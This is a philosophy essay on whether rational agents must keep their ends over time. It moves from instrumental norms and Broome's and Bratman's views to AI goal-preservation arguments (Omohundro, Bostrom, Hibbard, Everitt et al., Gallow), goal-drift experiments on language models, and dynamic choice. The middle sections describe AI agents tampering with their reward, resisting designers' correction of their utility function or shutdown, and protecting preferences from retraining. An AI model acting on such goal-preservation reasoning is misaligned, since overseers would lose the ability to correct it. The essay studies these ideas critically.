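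Dreier's argument shows that even someone who derives every other practical norm from desires must treat the norm of taking the means to one's ends differently. The argument doesn't show why people should obey that norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a sceptic might regard taking the means as a capacity she has, rather than as an end, and still ask why she should exercise it.

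Christine Korsgaard answers that the norm comes with having an end at all. Willing an end, unlike wishing for it, commits a person to taking the means. If Ines refuses to apply and has no other plan, her claim to be trying to save the clinic becomes doubtful. On this view, she needs no additional reason to be coherent, because she accepted the norm when she made saving the clinic her end.

It is hard to connect willing an end closely to taking the means while still allowing that people can fail to take them. If willing an end simply consisted in taking the means, nobody could will an end and fail to take them, but Korsgaard herself thinks that people must be able to violate a genuine norm. She can say instead that willing an end binds a person to take the means, which the person may still fail to do. But one failure doesn't destroy a person's agency. Even if Ines would cease to be an agent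 by ignoring every means to every end, that gives her little reason to post this particular application.

On Korsgaard's account, if Ines dropped the clinic each time a contrary desire appeared, it would be hard to distinguish her willing it from her following whichever desire was strongest at the moment. Korsgaard inferred that a person who wills an end must be able to hold on to it against some temptations, and that she needs to see a reason for the end to do so. This makes ends firmer than the wide requirement does, though Ines could still give up the clinic if she came to see that her reason for it was bad.

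### Norms on dropping an intention

Someone who drops ends freely can easily be coherent at any single time. Suppose Ines decides on the clinic on Monday and drops it on Tuesday, when she sees the grant form. She decides on the hospital instead, drops that on Wednesday when she sees the contract, and returns to the clinic on Thursday. At each moment she intends the means to whatever end she then has. If she is making a mistake, it must lie in how her intentions at different times relate to each other.

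Broome proposed a minimal requirement of this kind, which del Corral (2015), in *Diachronic Requirements on Practical Commitments*, quotes and criticises. For an act F and an earlier and a later time t₁ and t₂, it is roughly

R( I₁(F) ∧ no cancelling event between t₁ and t₂ → I₂(F) ∨ C₂(F) )

where I₁(F) and I₂(F) mean that the person intends F at each time, and C₂(F) means that she considers at t₂ whether to do F. Cancelling events include coming to believe that one has already done F or that F is impossible. These match the two grounds on which Cohen and Levesque's fanatical agent may drop a goal. But considering the question afresh is also a cancelling event, and this makes Broome's requirement far weaker. Ines may think again about the clinic and then leave for no particular reason. Broome (2001) had already held that a person can repudiate an intention without a reason, though until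 she does so she may not simply fail to act on it.

He made the requirement this weak so that deciding to do something would not by itself justify doing it. If the ruler decided on the murder yesterday, he can't change that today. Under a rule that whoever decided yesterday must still intend today, he could comply only by intending the murder. If he ought to comply, yesterday's decision would then have given him a reason for murder. Letting him reconsider gives him another way to comply.

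Broome described a breach of the requirement as forgetting one's intention. Del Corral objects that people can't be required not to forget, since someone might lose an intention by falling and hitting her head. Broome replies that amnesia from a blow is a cancelling event. Del Corral's objection to the role of reconsidering is harder to dismiss. Suppose you decide to tidy your desk, then discover some urgent emails and start to reconsider, but someone interrupts you before you reach a conclusion. Del Corral thinks your intention was only suspended, and that you could drop it only by deciding not to tidy.

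She would instead require anyone who intends to do something at a certain time to try to do it then, unless they have decided against it. Broome answers with a case in which your watch is slow. You intend to catch a bus by ten, but ten o'clock passes without your knowing it, so through no fault of your own you neither catch the bus nor try to. He nevertheless says he is not confident of his own requirement, which has to let people change their minds but not too often or too readily.

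Altner (2021), in *A counterfactual account of diachronic structural rationality*, argues that Broome's requirement lets agents give up an end too often, because it permits them to do so whenever they have reconsidered. Altner adapts Sartre's example of a student torn between joining the Free French and staying with an ageing parent. In the morning the student, Paula, decides to fight. She regrets leaving her mother, reconsiders in the evening and decides to stay. The next morning, troubled by her political ideals, she reconsiders again. She never violates Broome's requirement, because she reconsiders before each change, but she may go on until it is too late to do either. Broome could say that Paula should recognize the harm in repeatedly reconsidering and resolve to stop. But if her mother's health then collapsed, the resolution would keep her from reconsidering when she should.

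Altner proposes that a person should reconsider if and only if new information would have changed her overall assessment when she first deliberated. Ines could then ignore the news that the hospital has a better canteen than she thought, but perhaps not the news that the nurse is leaving. The test works less well when Ines herself has changed. If her devotion fades in the third year, we have to ask whether knowing this in advance would have changed her assessment in the spring. She might have judged then that the clinic deserved a doctor however she came to feel about it. The test would then rule out reconsidering because of a judgment she would have made when she cared more about the clinic than she does now.

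### When changing one's mind needs a reason

On a stricter view, dropping a decision without a reason is a fault in itself. Bratman has defended the strongest version, on which it is irrational to abandon an intention except for an alternative that one's reasons support better. If neither the clinic nor the hospital was better when Ines chose, she was free to take either post. Once she has chosen the clinic, though, it is irrational for her to switch to the hospital while her reasons stay the same. The argument is that a decision in such a case is meant to settle a question that reasons leave open. Someone who reverses it without a reason to prefer the alternative treats the question as though she had never answered it.

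This explains what is wrong with Paula, but it also rules out a single harmless switch. Suppose Ines changes her mind the morning after deciding, before she has told anyone or spent any money. She was free to choose the hospital the day before, and it is hard to see what mistake she makes by choosing it now. The harm done by repeated switching and the trust others may already have placed in the agent can explain most cases where changing one's mind seems wrong, without a norm that covers every case. In *Rational Planning Agency*, Bratman (2017) appeals to self-governance over time and describes the result as a modest conservatism about plans. In *On self-governance over time*, Tenenbaum (2021) grants for the sake of argument that self-governance supports coherence at a time, but doubts that it can support norms across time.

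The norms treat Ines's possible changes as follows:

| What Ines does | Wide-scope coherence | Broome's minimal requirement | Strict persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the end but refuses a means she believes she must now intend | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Lets the intention lapse without thinking about it | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Reconsiders and takes a post that is no better | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
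| Reconsiders and takes a post that her reasons favour | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

Wide-scope coherence doesn't fix an end. Broome's requirement makes an agent keep an intention only until she reconsiders it. Strict persistence makes her keep it until she has a better reason to do something else, so its effect depends on what counts as a reason. If Ines's reasons come from her desires, losing her devotion to the clinic can itself give her better reason to choose the hospital, and even the strict norm then allows her to leave. If they come from the value of the work, which hasn't changed, her loss of interest may give her no reason to leave, and the norm then requires her to stay. The strict norm is therefore little help to an instrumentalist who wants her end to stay fixed, because on his own theory of reasons it allows her to give up the end once she no longer wants it enough.

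## Whether an agent has reason to protect the ends it has

Even if rationality allows Ines to give up the clinic, she may have reason not to become someone who would want to. Suppose the city hospital invites her to work there for a month before she decides about its post. The clinic can manage without her for that long, but she thinks there is a 0.3 chance that city life will end her devotion and that she will then take the post. Staying scored 8 earlier and leaving scored 5. If she declines the invitation she will stay, which scores 8. If she accepts it, the score is

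0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 5 = 7.1

By her present ranking, the month away lowers her expected utility by 0.9, although nothing happens to the clinic during that time. The loss comes entirely from what she might do afterwards if her ends have changed.

### The argument for goal preservation

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave the general argument in 2008, in "The Basic AI Drives". An agent is more likely to achieve its goal if its future self is still working towards it. A sufficiently intelligent agent will realise this, so it will try to prevent changes to its goal, including changes it could make by rewriting its own program. By a "drive" Omohundro meant a tendency, not necessarily a conscious motive, but *Instrumental succession* notes that critics still found the word too human. The philosopher Nick Bostrom restated the drives as instrumental values, and in 2012 he called this one goal-content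 integrity. It covers only final goals, because an agent will want to replace its instrumental goals when it learns of better means, as Ines might when a new road brings the city hospital within reach.

Bostrom's list of such values also includes survival, resources, better technology and greater intelligence. His instrumental convergence thesis is that these things would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals, so agents with very different goals are likely to pursue them. He combines it with the orthogonality thesis, that an agent of any intelligence could have almost any final goal. If both are right, people can predict some of what a very capable artificial agent would do without knowing its final goals, for example that it would resist its designers' attempts to correct them.

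Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that the two parts of the thesis can differ in truth, since it may be true that having something would help an agent but false that the agent should pursue it. Being a billionaire would help Gallow with his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. An agent can also lose more by protecting an end than it gains. If a month at the hospital would teach Ines techniques that raised the clinic's chances with her from 0.8 to 0.95, accepting would score 0.7 × 9.5 + 0.3 × 5 = 8.15, and she should go despite the risk to her devotion.

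Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that the thesis also needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. He considers accounts based on probability and on fit, and thinks neither kind supports Bostrom's alarming conclusions. We can avoid the difficulty in Ines's case because she is comparing two definite options, and one gives the clinic a better chance. It is harder to avoid when nobody has specified the agent's goal or its alternatives.

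### Hibbard's proof

Omohundro's argument was informal, but Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proved a version of the claim while working on a different problem. Other researchers had described agents that could place a "delusion box" between themselves and the world to feed them whatever observations scored highest. Hibbard showed with two examples that an agent can avoid choosing the box if its utility depends on its model of the world and not just on what it observes. He then asked whether such an agent might alter its utility function so that the box became attractive.

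In his framework, a policy π takes the history h of everything the agent has done and observed, and returns an action a together with the policy π′ that the agent will use next. The value of a policy is

v(π, h) = u(h) + γ · v(π′, ha), where π(h) = (a, π′)

Here ha is the history with the new action added, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later utility less weight. The value after an action is an average over the observations that might follow it. At each step, the agent π* chooses the action and next policy that together have the highest value.

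Hibbard proved by contradiction that π* always chooses to remain π*. If switching to another policy were strictly better, the other policy would do better than π* after some later observation. But π* would choose the best pair available at that point, so the other policy could not do better.

The proof assumes that the discount γ is constant and that nothing in the environment can read or alter the agent's program. It also assumes that the agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement, so it keeps its present policy in a tie. Hibbard thought this last assumption reasonable, since rewriting oneself takes effort. The agent can still learn, because its beliefs already depend on its history and a new belief does not count as a modification.

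The formula uses one function u throughout. However the agent might alter itself, it scores the results by the utility function it has now.

### Which function scores the future

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, made that assumption explicit and examined what happens without it. In their model, one part of each action affects the world, and the other selects the agent's utility function for the next step. The agent can select any function in a given set, including its current one. Every function gives each step a utility between 0 and 1.

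Write hₖ for the history up to and including step k, and uₖ for the utility function in force at step k. At step t, an agent could add up future utility in either of two ways:

Scored by today's function: Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ · uₜ(hₖ), summed over k = t, t + 1, …

Scored by whatever function it will have: Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ · uₖ₊₁(hₖ), summed over k = t, t + 1, …

Everitt and colleagues call an agent "hedonistic" if it uses the second sum. Agents that use the first sum differ in how they predict their own behaviour. A "realistic" agent recognises that if it installs a new utility function, its later actions will serve that function. An "ignorant" agent predicts that it will keep following its current policy whatever utility function it installs.

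In their example, an agent plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. It receives a reward between 0 and 1 after each step, and its utility equals the reward. The designer wants the agent to play well. But the agent discovers that a bug in the interface lets it type a command that changes its utility function to one that always returns 1.

Some invented figures show how the three agents would assess the command. Let γ be 0.9, so a utility of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Suppose the agent earns an average reward of 0.6 while it is trying to win and 0.1 once it no longer cares which moves it makes. As in the model, it can make a move and change its function in the same step.

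| Agent | Function that scores later steps | Behaviour it predicts after the change | Value of keeping its function | Value of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one in force at each step | Makes no difference | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Today's | Continues to play well | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | Today's | Plays carelessly | 6 | 1.5 |

The realistic agent adds 0.6 for the present move to 0.9 × 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 0.9 for all later moves, for a total of 1.5.

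Theorem 14 in their paper generalises the first row. A policy that always installs the constant function is optimal for a hedonistic agent, because it obtains 1/(1 − γ), the most any policy could obtain. This is true whatever the agent does in the world, so it no longer has any reason to play chess. In the worst case, it cares only about surviving to go on receiving its utility, and might be hard to stop. Alternatively, it might not care whether anyone shuts it down.

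The ignorant agent does not foresee how modifying itself would affect its later choices. Everitt and colleagues prove that a modification makes no difference to the value this agent calculates. It does not aim to change its utility function, but it has no reason to avoid doing so, and it might damage its own circuitry as a result.

Theorem 16 shows that if a realistic agent's initial policy is optimal by the realistic value function, then its action at every later step will be as good, by its original utility function, as the one its initial policy would have chosen. The proof is by induction. A new policy that would act badly after some possible observation has a lower expected value than one that would not, so an agent choosing optimally won't adopt it. The next policy therefore also chooses optimally, and the same argument applies to the step after it.

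Hibbard's result relied on his rule for ties. Everitt and colleagues improve on it by showing that the agent makes only harmless changes however it breaks ties. It might, for instance, rewrite its program to run faster, or even adopt a policy that would act badly in circumstances that will never arise.

The theorem still allows the agent to tamper with the program that issues its reward, instead of earning it by playing chess, because the agent's utility is the reward it receives. Everitt and colleagues also assume that the agent knows what each modification would do, and that nobody else can change its utility function.

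They acknowledge that a realistic agent does well by its original function almost by definition, since that is the function it maximises. The theorem therefore proves only that agents who judge the future by their present ends, and who foresee how a change would affect their behaviour, have no reason to make a change that would lead them to act worse by those ends. It doesn't prove that rational agents must judge the future that way. Human beings face the same choice, described earlier, between using their present preferences and using all their preferences over time.

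If Ines scored each year by the ends she had in that year, a pill that made her delighted with an empty building would count as a solution to the clinic's troubles. Most people would say that taking it would be abandoning the clinic, which suggests that they think Ines cares about the clinic and not about having her wishes satisfied, whatever they turn out to be. But someone might also have the satisfaction of her wishes among her present ends, as Fehige thinks people generally do. The pill would then serve an end she already has, and she could reasonably take it if that end outweighed the clinic.

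### When protecting an end prevents correction

A realistic agent protects its present utility function, which is a problem if that function is wrong. Everitt and colleagues note that the agent would resist if its designers tried to correct a mistake in the original function. They describe a related problem for agents that are supposed to learn what to value. An agent that learns by replacing one utility function with another has a reason to modify itself so that it stops learning. It may also rewrite itself to stop exploring its surroundings if exploration lowers its expected utility.

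Whether an agent has reason to protect her ends depends largely on whether the model treats what she learns as changing her final ends or her beliefs about how to achieve them. Suppose Ines's final end is that this clinic stay open. A month in the city that convinces her to care about something else is a loss by that standard. Suppose instead that her final end is to do whatever medical work is most worthwhile, and the clinic was her best guess. If the month might show her that she guessed wrong, she has a reason to go, because better information helps her achieve the end she already has. She would still have a reason to avoid the month if she expected it only to make her comfortable and incurious.

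Any flaw in an end is also a flaw in the argument for protecting it. The ruler who means to stay in power by killing his rival might notice that conversations with his sister make him less ambitious. By his present ranking, he has a reason to stop seeing her. But it doesn't follow that he ought to, just as his ambition doesn't justify the murder.

### Agents with randomly drawn desires

Everitt's group and Hibbard began with a given utility function. Bostrom wanted to draw conclusions about agents whose goals are unknown, which requires a claim about how often a goal gives an agent reason to preserve it.

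*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) distinguishes three strengths such a claim could have. In its setup, a randomly generated expected-utility maximiser chooses between two actions, one of which leads to a situation that ranks higher by some standard, such as the agent's power. The goal of ranking high is weakly convergent if the agent is always at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked situation as the lower. It is strictly convergent if the agent is always more likely to choose the higher-ranked situation, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1.

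Gallow considers a hypothetical superintelligent agent called Sia. Sia's utility function scores whole possible worlds, and we know only that it was drawn at random. He assumes that every world has the same expected score, that each score is as likely to fall a given distance above that value as below it, and that the scores are independent of one another.

In his simplest case of desire preservation, Sia first decides whether to keep its desires and then chooses between a and b. If it changes its desires, it will prefer a. The case has an obvious counterpart in Ines's choice about the month in the city, if we let a be the city post and b the clinic, and suppose that the month is sure to end her devotion. There are four worlds:

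- she keeps her devotion and takes the city post
- she keeps her devotion and stays at the clinic
- she loses her devotion and takes the city post
- she loses her devotion and stays at the clinic

The last world will not come about, because without her devotion she would take the city post. If she keeps her devotion, she will choose whichever of the first two worlds scores higher. She therefore keeps it exactly when

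max( D(keep, city), D(keep, clinic) ) > D(lose, city)

Gallow concludes that an agent with random desires is more than 50% likely to keep them in this case. If all the scores are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, ties have probability zero and each of the three scores in the formula is equally likely to be the highest. The chance that "lose, city" is the highest is 1/3, so the agent keeps its desires with probability 2/3.

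This calculation allows the agent to care about whether its desires change, and even to want them to change. If agents care only about a and b, none of them strictly prefers the change. Half of the possible agents prefer b and strictly prefer to keep their desires. The other half prefer a and are indifferent, because they will get a either way.

The figure of 2/3 depends on independence, which is not very realistic, because someone who loves the city would probably rate both city worlds highly. Suppose an agent cares mainly about whether it gets a or b, and has only a slight, random preference about whether its desires change. If it prefers b, it keeps its desires. If it prefers a, whether it keeps them depends on the slight preference, which is equally likely to go either way. The chance that it keeps its desires rises to 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4.

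The chance that an agent keeps its desires also depends on how many options each choice leaves open. If keeping them left it with ten choices instead of two, while changing them still led to a single result, it would have a 10/11 chance of keeping them, assuming the value it places on each outcome is drawn independently. Gallow finds the same mechanism in a game where Sia may take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for others. An agent with random desires is likely to wait, because it takes today's prize only if it prefers that prize to all the others. The agent in the first example protects its desires because keeping them lets it choose among several outcomes by its present standard. That advantage might disappear if changing its desires opened more choices than it closed.

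### When changing a goal is the best way to serve it

A stronger form of the goal preservation argument holds that an agent would never choose to change its goals. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* sets out this argument in discussing work by Totschnig. If an agent cares only about maximising its utility function, and can predict that an action would alter that function, it will not take the action, because doing so would lead it to stop maximising its original function.

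In Gallow's counterexample, an agent called Sia repeatedly chooses between two buttons and wants only to press the left one as often as possible. Pressing the left button makes Sia want only to press the right one as often as possible. Pressing the right button gives Sia the goal of pressing the left one.

Sia already has the goal that the right button would give it, which is to press left. Pressing right would therefore preserve its goal but do nothing to achieve it. With nine presses to come, an agent that kept this goal to the end would press right every time and score zero. If Sia presses left now, it will then want to press right, and doing so will make it want to press left again. It will alternate between the buttons and press left five times, so giving up its present goal is the best way to achieve it.

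The example is artificial, but people can be in a similar position. If Ines cares so intensely about the clinic that she can't sleep and will have to resign within a year, she might do more for it by learning to care less. Bostrom allowed for such cases, including ones where an agent gains by changing its goals to become more acceptable to others.

They don't contradict Theorem 16, because in that model an agent can always keep its present function whatever it does in the world, whereas Sia can't press the left button without changing its desires. But they do refute the claim that an agent would never choose to alter its function. An agent that judges everything by its present goal will also use that goal to judge whether to keep it.

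Gallow regards desire preservation as the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. He found no similar tendency to seek survival, technology or resources as such. But he specified each decision himself, because he knew of no natural way to assign probabilities to all the decisions an agent might face. The 2/3 figure applies to only one decision, so it does not establish even weak convergence. He also assumed, only for the sake of argument, that an agent's desires would be like random draws. An agent trained for a task might be much more likely to want to do that task than to want anything else.

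### The timing problem

The arguments so far treat keeping a goal as a means to achieving it. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) accept that it often is, but deny that an agent who gives up a goal makes an instrumental mistake. They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. Bostrom can appeal only to means-rationality, because he wants his thesis to apply to agents with almost any final goal.

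In one of their cases, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she decides to abandon this goal, and on Tuesday she declines a friend's offer of cake. She neglected no means on Monday, since nobody was offering her cake, and by Tuesday eating it was no longer her goal. So she never had a goal and failed to take a means that the goal then required.

This fits the wide-scope norm, which people can satisfy by giving up an end. It is a claim about what rationality forbids, not a prediction that artificial agents will change their goals. An agent might have other reasons to keep its goals. If a person's life would go worse without a certain project, she may be making a mistake about her own good by dropping it. Southan, Ward and Semler don't rely on this kind of reason, because an artificial agent might have no well-being to protect.

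The delay objection is that Ronya is irrational on Monday night, because she still has the goal then and ensures that she will not achieve it. People can be irrational in this way. If Ines intends to drive to the valley tomorrow and throws away her only car key tonight, she is irrational tonight, even though she won't need the key until morning.

Southan and colleagues agree about cases like the key but think Ronya's is different. Without the key, Ines will wake up with a goal she can't pursue. When the "means" an agent gets rid of is the goal itself, she will never be in that position, because she will no longer have the goal by the time it goes unachieved.

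On Monday Ronya wanted to eat cake whenever someone offered it, and on Tuesday someone offered it and she didn't eat it. The goal-first objection is that we should judge her by the goal she had on Monday, whether or not she still has it. The reply distinguishes "the goal" from "her goal". On this view, Ronya failed by the standard of the goal, but means-rationality concerns only an agent's relation to the goals she has.

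### Whether keeping the goal is a necessary means

Critics reply that means-irrationality consists in failing to take a means that one believes necessary to a goal, which can happen long before the goal fails. A person can also take every sensible step and fail through bad luck, without being means-irrational.

Their case adapts another example from the paper. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button today, she will lose the goal overnight and never finish. She knows this and doesn't press it. She will have no goal to neglect tomorrow, but today she has the goal, believes that she will achieve it only if she now intends to press the button, and doesn't intend to. The wide-scope norm forbids this combination, even when the necessary means is a way of preserving the goal itself.

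The reply seems right about Marian, but it works less well against someone who gives up a goal immediately. If Marian stops wanting a blue wall at the moment she decides against the button, she never has the goal while refusing the means, so the wide-scope norm allows what she does. Ines would break the norm, however, if she intended the clinic to survive, believed it would survive only if she refused the month in the city, and accepted anyway with her devotion unchanged.

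Defenders of goal preservation could answer that giving up a goal on the spot is still a decision. The agent has the goal until she decides, and the decision is bad by that goal's standard. Everitt and colleagues treat it this way in their model, where choosing the next utility function is part of an action, which the agent scores like any other. On the other view, dropping an end is a change of attitude, which the agent need not justify as a means to anything. The norm on intentions does not determine which view is correct.

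The answer to the delay objection is also hard to accept when it is applied to death. If Ines dies tonight, she will have no goals tomorrow either. The reasoning that excuses Marian would seem to excuse someone who wanted above all to finish a book, knew that only she could write it, and let herself die for no reason, because she would never have a goal at the time of failing to achieve it. Yet most of us would say she had neglected the most obvious means to her end.

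One could also argue, as Tenenbaum does, that a mistake need not happen at a particular moment. But the dawdling cook in his example still wants a cake at the end of the afternoon, whereas an agent who has dropped her end no longer has a long project to fail at.

### What each side takes a goal to be

Much of this disagreement comes from the word "goal". In the formal models it means a utility function that ranks whole courses of events, including those in which the agent later wants something else. Suppose an agent's utility is the number of paperclips it makes over its lifetime. If its goal changed to baking cakes, it would make fewer paperclips, so its current utility function ranks the change low, even though the agent wouldn't mind afterwards. An agent that counted only the paperclips it would make in the next minute might be indifferent to the change. Some critics therefore suspect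 that the timing argument works only for extremely short-sighted agents. Southan and colleagues reply that their argument doesn't depend on how far ahead an agent looks.

Some critics think of a goal as an end that an agent intends to bring about. Means-rationality governs how the agent's other intentions must fit with that end while the agent has it, but doesn't require the agent to keep it. An agent could have such an end without caring about its survival in the way a person cares about her children. Other critics find this hard to recognise as a goal. If an employee told her manager that finishing a report was her goal, but had no desire to see it finished, the manager might think she was lying.

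An agent can have the same end under either conception. Ines's end is to keep the clinic open, but that doesn't settle whether she judges next year by the ends she has now or by those she will have then. The hedonistic and realistic chess agents also start with the same utility function, but only one of them has any reason to protect it. Bostrom's argument therefore requires not only that an agent has a final goal, but also that it cares now about later outcomes, judges them by its present standard, and counts its own future motives among their causes.

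Ines meets that description if she is devoted to the clinic itself. She then has some reason to refuse the month in the city, though the skills she might learn there could outweigh it. If she merely intends to run the clinic for as long as she feels like it, she has no such reason, because she would not be failing at anything she set out to do if she lost interest.

### Whether language models keep an assigned goal

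In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models keep to an assigned goal during a long task. The models traded stocks in a simulation. Each received a goal in its standing instructions and then faced pressure to pursue a competing one. Every model drifted to some degree, though the best performer, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with extra supporting software, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). Drift was correlated with a growing tendency to repeat patterns from the record of the task as that record became longer.

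*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) used the same simulation with newer models, which largely kept to their goals even under deliberate pressure. But when a run started with the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, the newer models often continued the drift, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently. How well a model followed higher-priority instructions in general did not reliably predict its resistance. A second simulation, in which agents decided the order of treatment in an emergency room, gave preliminary signs of the same effect.

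Nobody asked these agents whether to keep their goals, so they did not face Ines's choice about the month in the city. They also may not have foreseen that a long record would change their behaviour. Their drift resembles an intention that lapses without reconsideration, so it doesn't refute Omohundro, whose argument concerns agents that can foresee a change. In other experiments, models have acted in ways that would protect their existing preferences from retraining. A model could in principle resist a change that its developers announce and still drift under the influence of its own earlier output.

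## How to choose now when one's ends will change

An agent can plan for a change in its goals only if it foresees the change, as Ines sometimes can. Suppose the city hospital offers her a year's specialist training. She knows from colleagues who took it that by the end she will no longer want to work in the valley. The table gives invented figures for how she ranks the outcomes now and how she would rank them after the year.

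| What happens | Worth to Ines now | Worth to Ines after a year in the city |
|---|---|---|
| She stays at the clinic | 6 | 1 |
| She trains and returns | 10 | 4 |
| She trains and does not return | 0 | 10 |

Today she chooses between staying and training. If she trains, she chooses again in a year whether to return. If she stays, she keeps her present ranking.

### Three ways through the tree

A naive chooser picks the plan that looks best to her now and assumes that she will carry it out. Ines sees that training and returning is worth 10, so she sets off. When the year is over, returning is worth 4 to her and staying in the city is worth 10, so she stays. Her original ranking gives that outcome 0, the lowest value of the three.

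A sophisticated chooser starts from the last choice and works backwards. Ines predicts that she won't return after training, so she doesn't count training and then returning as an option. She compares staying, worth 6, with training and not returning, worth 0, and chooses to stay.

A resolute chooser adopts the plan that looks best and later carries it out because she adopted it. Ines trains, returns and gets 10.

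In the 1950s, the economist Robert Strotz described naive consumers, who keep revising their plans, and sophisticated ones, who choose the best plan among those they would actually follow. Peter Hammond's *Changing Tastes and Coherent Dynamic Choice* (1976) used a tree like Ines's, in which someone wants to try an addictive drug and then stop, but will not want to stop once he has tried it. Resolute choice comes from McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990).

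Strotz's consumers change their minds because they discount the future, giving a reward less weight the further off it is. Suppose someone values a reward at its size divided by one plus the number of days until it comes. Today, a reward of 5 in ten days is worth 5/11, or 0.45, and a reward of 10 in twelve days is worth 10/13, or 0.77, so she plans to wait for the larger one. Ten days later, the smaller reward is immediate and worth 5, while the larger is worth 10/3, or 3.3, so she takes the smaller. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* uses reversals of this kind to explain why a person who sincerely plans to save for retirement may never start. She wants the same things throughout and only her distance from them changes, whereas Ines will come to want something different and go on wanting it.

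Experiments suggest that people follow different rules. In *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?* (2007), most subjects were naive or resolute and very few were sophisticated. Hey and Panaccione, in *Myopic, Naive, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, studied decisions about a sum of money and found that most subjects were resolute, a significant minority were sophisticated and few were naive.

### Binding oneself in advance

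A sophisticated Ines wants the 10 but doesn't trust her later self to deliver it. Ulysses had a similar problem. He wanted to hear the Sirens sing but knew the song would make him steer towards them, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his orders to untie him.

Verbeek (2008), in *Reasons and Intentions*, calls this external commitment. Ulysses removed an option. He could instead have bet his crew a large sum that he would sail past, which would have left the option open but made it expensive, or had himself hypnotised so that he would judge differently when the time came. Ines could sign a contract with the health authority that penalises her if she doesn't return. Her later self will prefer the city by 10 − 4 = 6, so the penalty has to be a loss of more than 6 to that self. Signing is worth it to her present self if the fees and lost freedom add up to less than 10 − 6 = 4.

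Verbeek doubts that a bet of this sort is really a commitment, since buying a train ticket also makes one option cheaper. He also points out that Ulysses sailed on because of the ropes, not because of his earlier decision. Similarly, a contract might get Ines back to the valley without giving her any reason to think she ought to be there.

Ulysses could expect to be grateful for the ropes as soon as the singing stopped, but Ines, after a year of thinking about medicine in a new setting, may resent the contract for the rest of her career. This difference bears on whether she should sign.

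### Whether shifting ends lead to a sure loss

Foreseeable changes of preference seem to expose an agent to a loss that no rational person should suffer. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) gives the example of a friend with spare tickets for two musicals, *Hamilton* and *In the Heights*. You prefer *Hamilton* in the morning and *In the Heights* in the afternoon. In the morning, the friend offers you *In the Heights* for free or *Hamilton* for, say, $5, and you pay for *Hamilton*. In the afternoon, you pay another $5 to swap. You end the day $10 poorer, with a ticket you could have had for free. Someone might conclude that a rational agent's ends must stay constant.

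The trick works on a naive chooser. If you know in the morning that you will switch, you can see that paying $5 would get you the *Hamilton* ticket for only a few hours, so you take the other one. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets or trades that guarantees a loss, and *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* finds that agents are less vulnerable to Dutch books if they make only plans they will not revise. But foresight doesn't remove every loss. A sophisticated Ines stays at the clinic, even though she ranks training and returning above staying both now (10 to 6) and later (4 to 1).

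Pettigrew has a more general answer. Being open to a bad series of trades doesn't mean you will make one, since you may never meet a friend offering those tickets at those prices. If you had preferred *In the Heights* all day, you would have saved $10. But if the friend had offered a single choice in the morning, with no chance to swap, you would then have chosen the show you actually liked less at the time. No constant ranking does better than the changing one in every situation, judged by both your morning and afternoon preferences.

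He contrasts this with incoherent probabilities. Suppose someone thinks Andi is more likely to be under five feet tall than under six. A bookmaker can offer her bets on which she loses whatever Andi's height. Her probabilities are at fault because the payoffs have a fixed value to her, and on that scale some coherent set of probabilities would serve her better on average over the bets she might face, however tall Andi is. When preferences shift, there is no fixed scale for the comparison.

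This seems right. The ticket example shows that changing one's mind can be expensive, which is a reason to avoid some changes and perhaps to pay for a contract. But it doesn't support any particular end, since a person who fixed on a foolish ambition at twenty and never wavered would also avoid losing money to the friend with the tickets.

### Kavka's toxin

Resolute choice avoids the loss that a sophisticated Ines suffers, but it requires her to carry out a plan when she would prefer not to. Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle (1983) tests whether that can be rational. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. You keep the money even if you don't drink it. You may not hire a hypnotist or arrange a penalty for failing to drink.

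Most people would gladly be ill for a day for a million dollars. In the toxin puzzle, however, the money is paid for intending tonight to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon, whether or not one then drinks it. By tomorrow afternoon the payment will be settled, and drinking will bring only the illness. A sophisticated chooser foresees this and expects not to drink, so she can't form the intention and doesn't get the money.

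Gauthier and McClennen think that a rational person would drink the toxin, because a plan that was rational to form is rational to carry out. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains their view, being rational means following whichever way of deliberating best serves one's concerns, and this sometimes requires an act that does not serve them. People who stick to plans that they did well to adopt leave the billionaire's house with a million dollars and a day's illness, while people who reconsider at every step leave with nothing.

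Many people find it absurd to drink the toxin once the money is in the bank, and Bratman's test of later regret rules it out. On this test, you should keep your plan to have only one drink at the party because you would be sorry tomorrow if you broke it, but you should not drink the toxin because you would be sorry if you did.

In *Bratman on Intending*, Alberts takes Bratman to mean that you should form the intention to drink, collect the money and then not drink. He objects that nobody can intend to do what she is sure she won't do. The objection is decisive against that combination. Anyone who agrees with Bratman that you shouldn't drink should admit that a clear-headed person can't earn the million. A plan that would be irrational to carry out can be worth having, but a person who sees the whole situation can't adopt it by reasoning.

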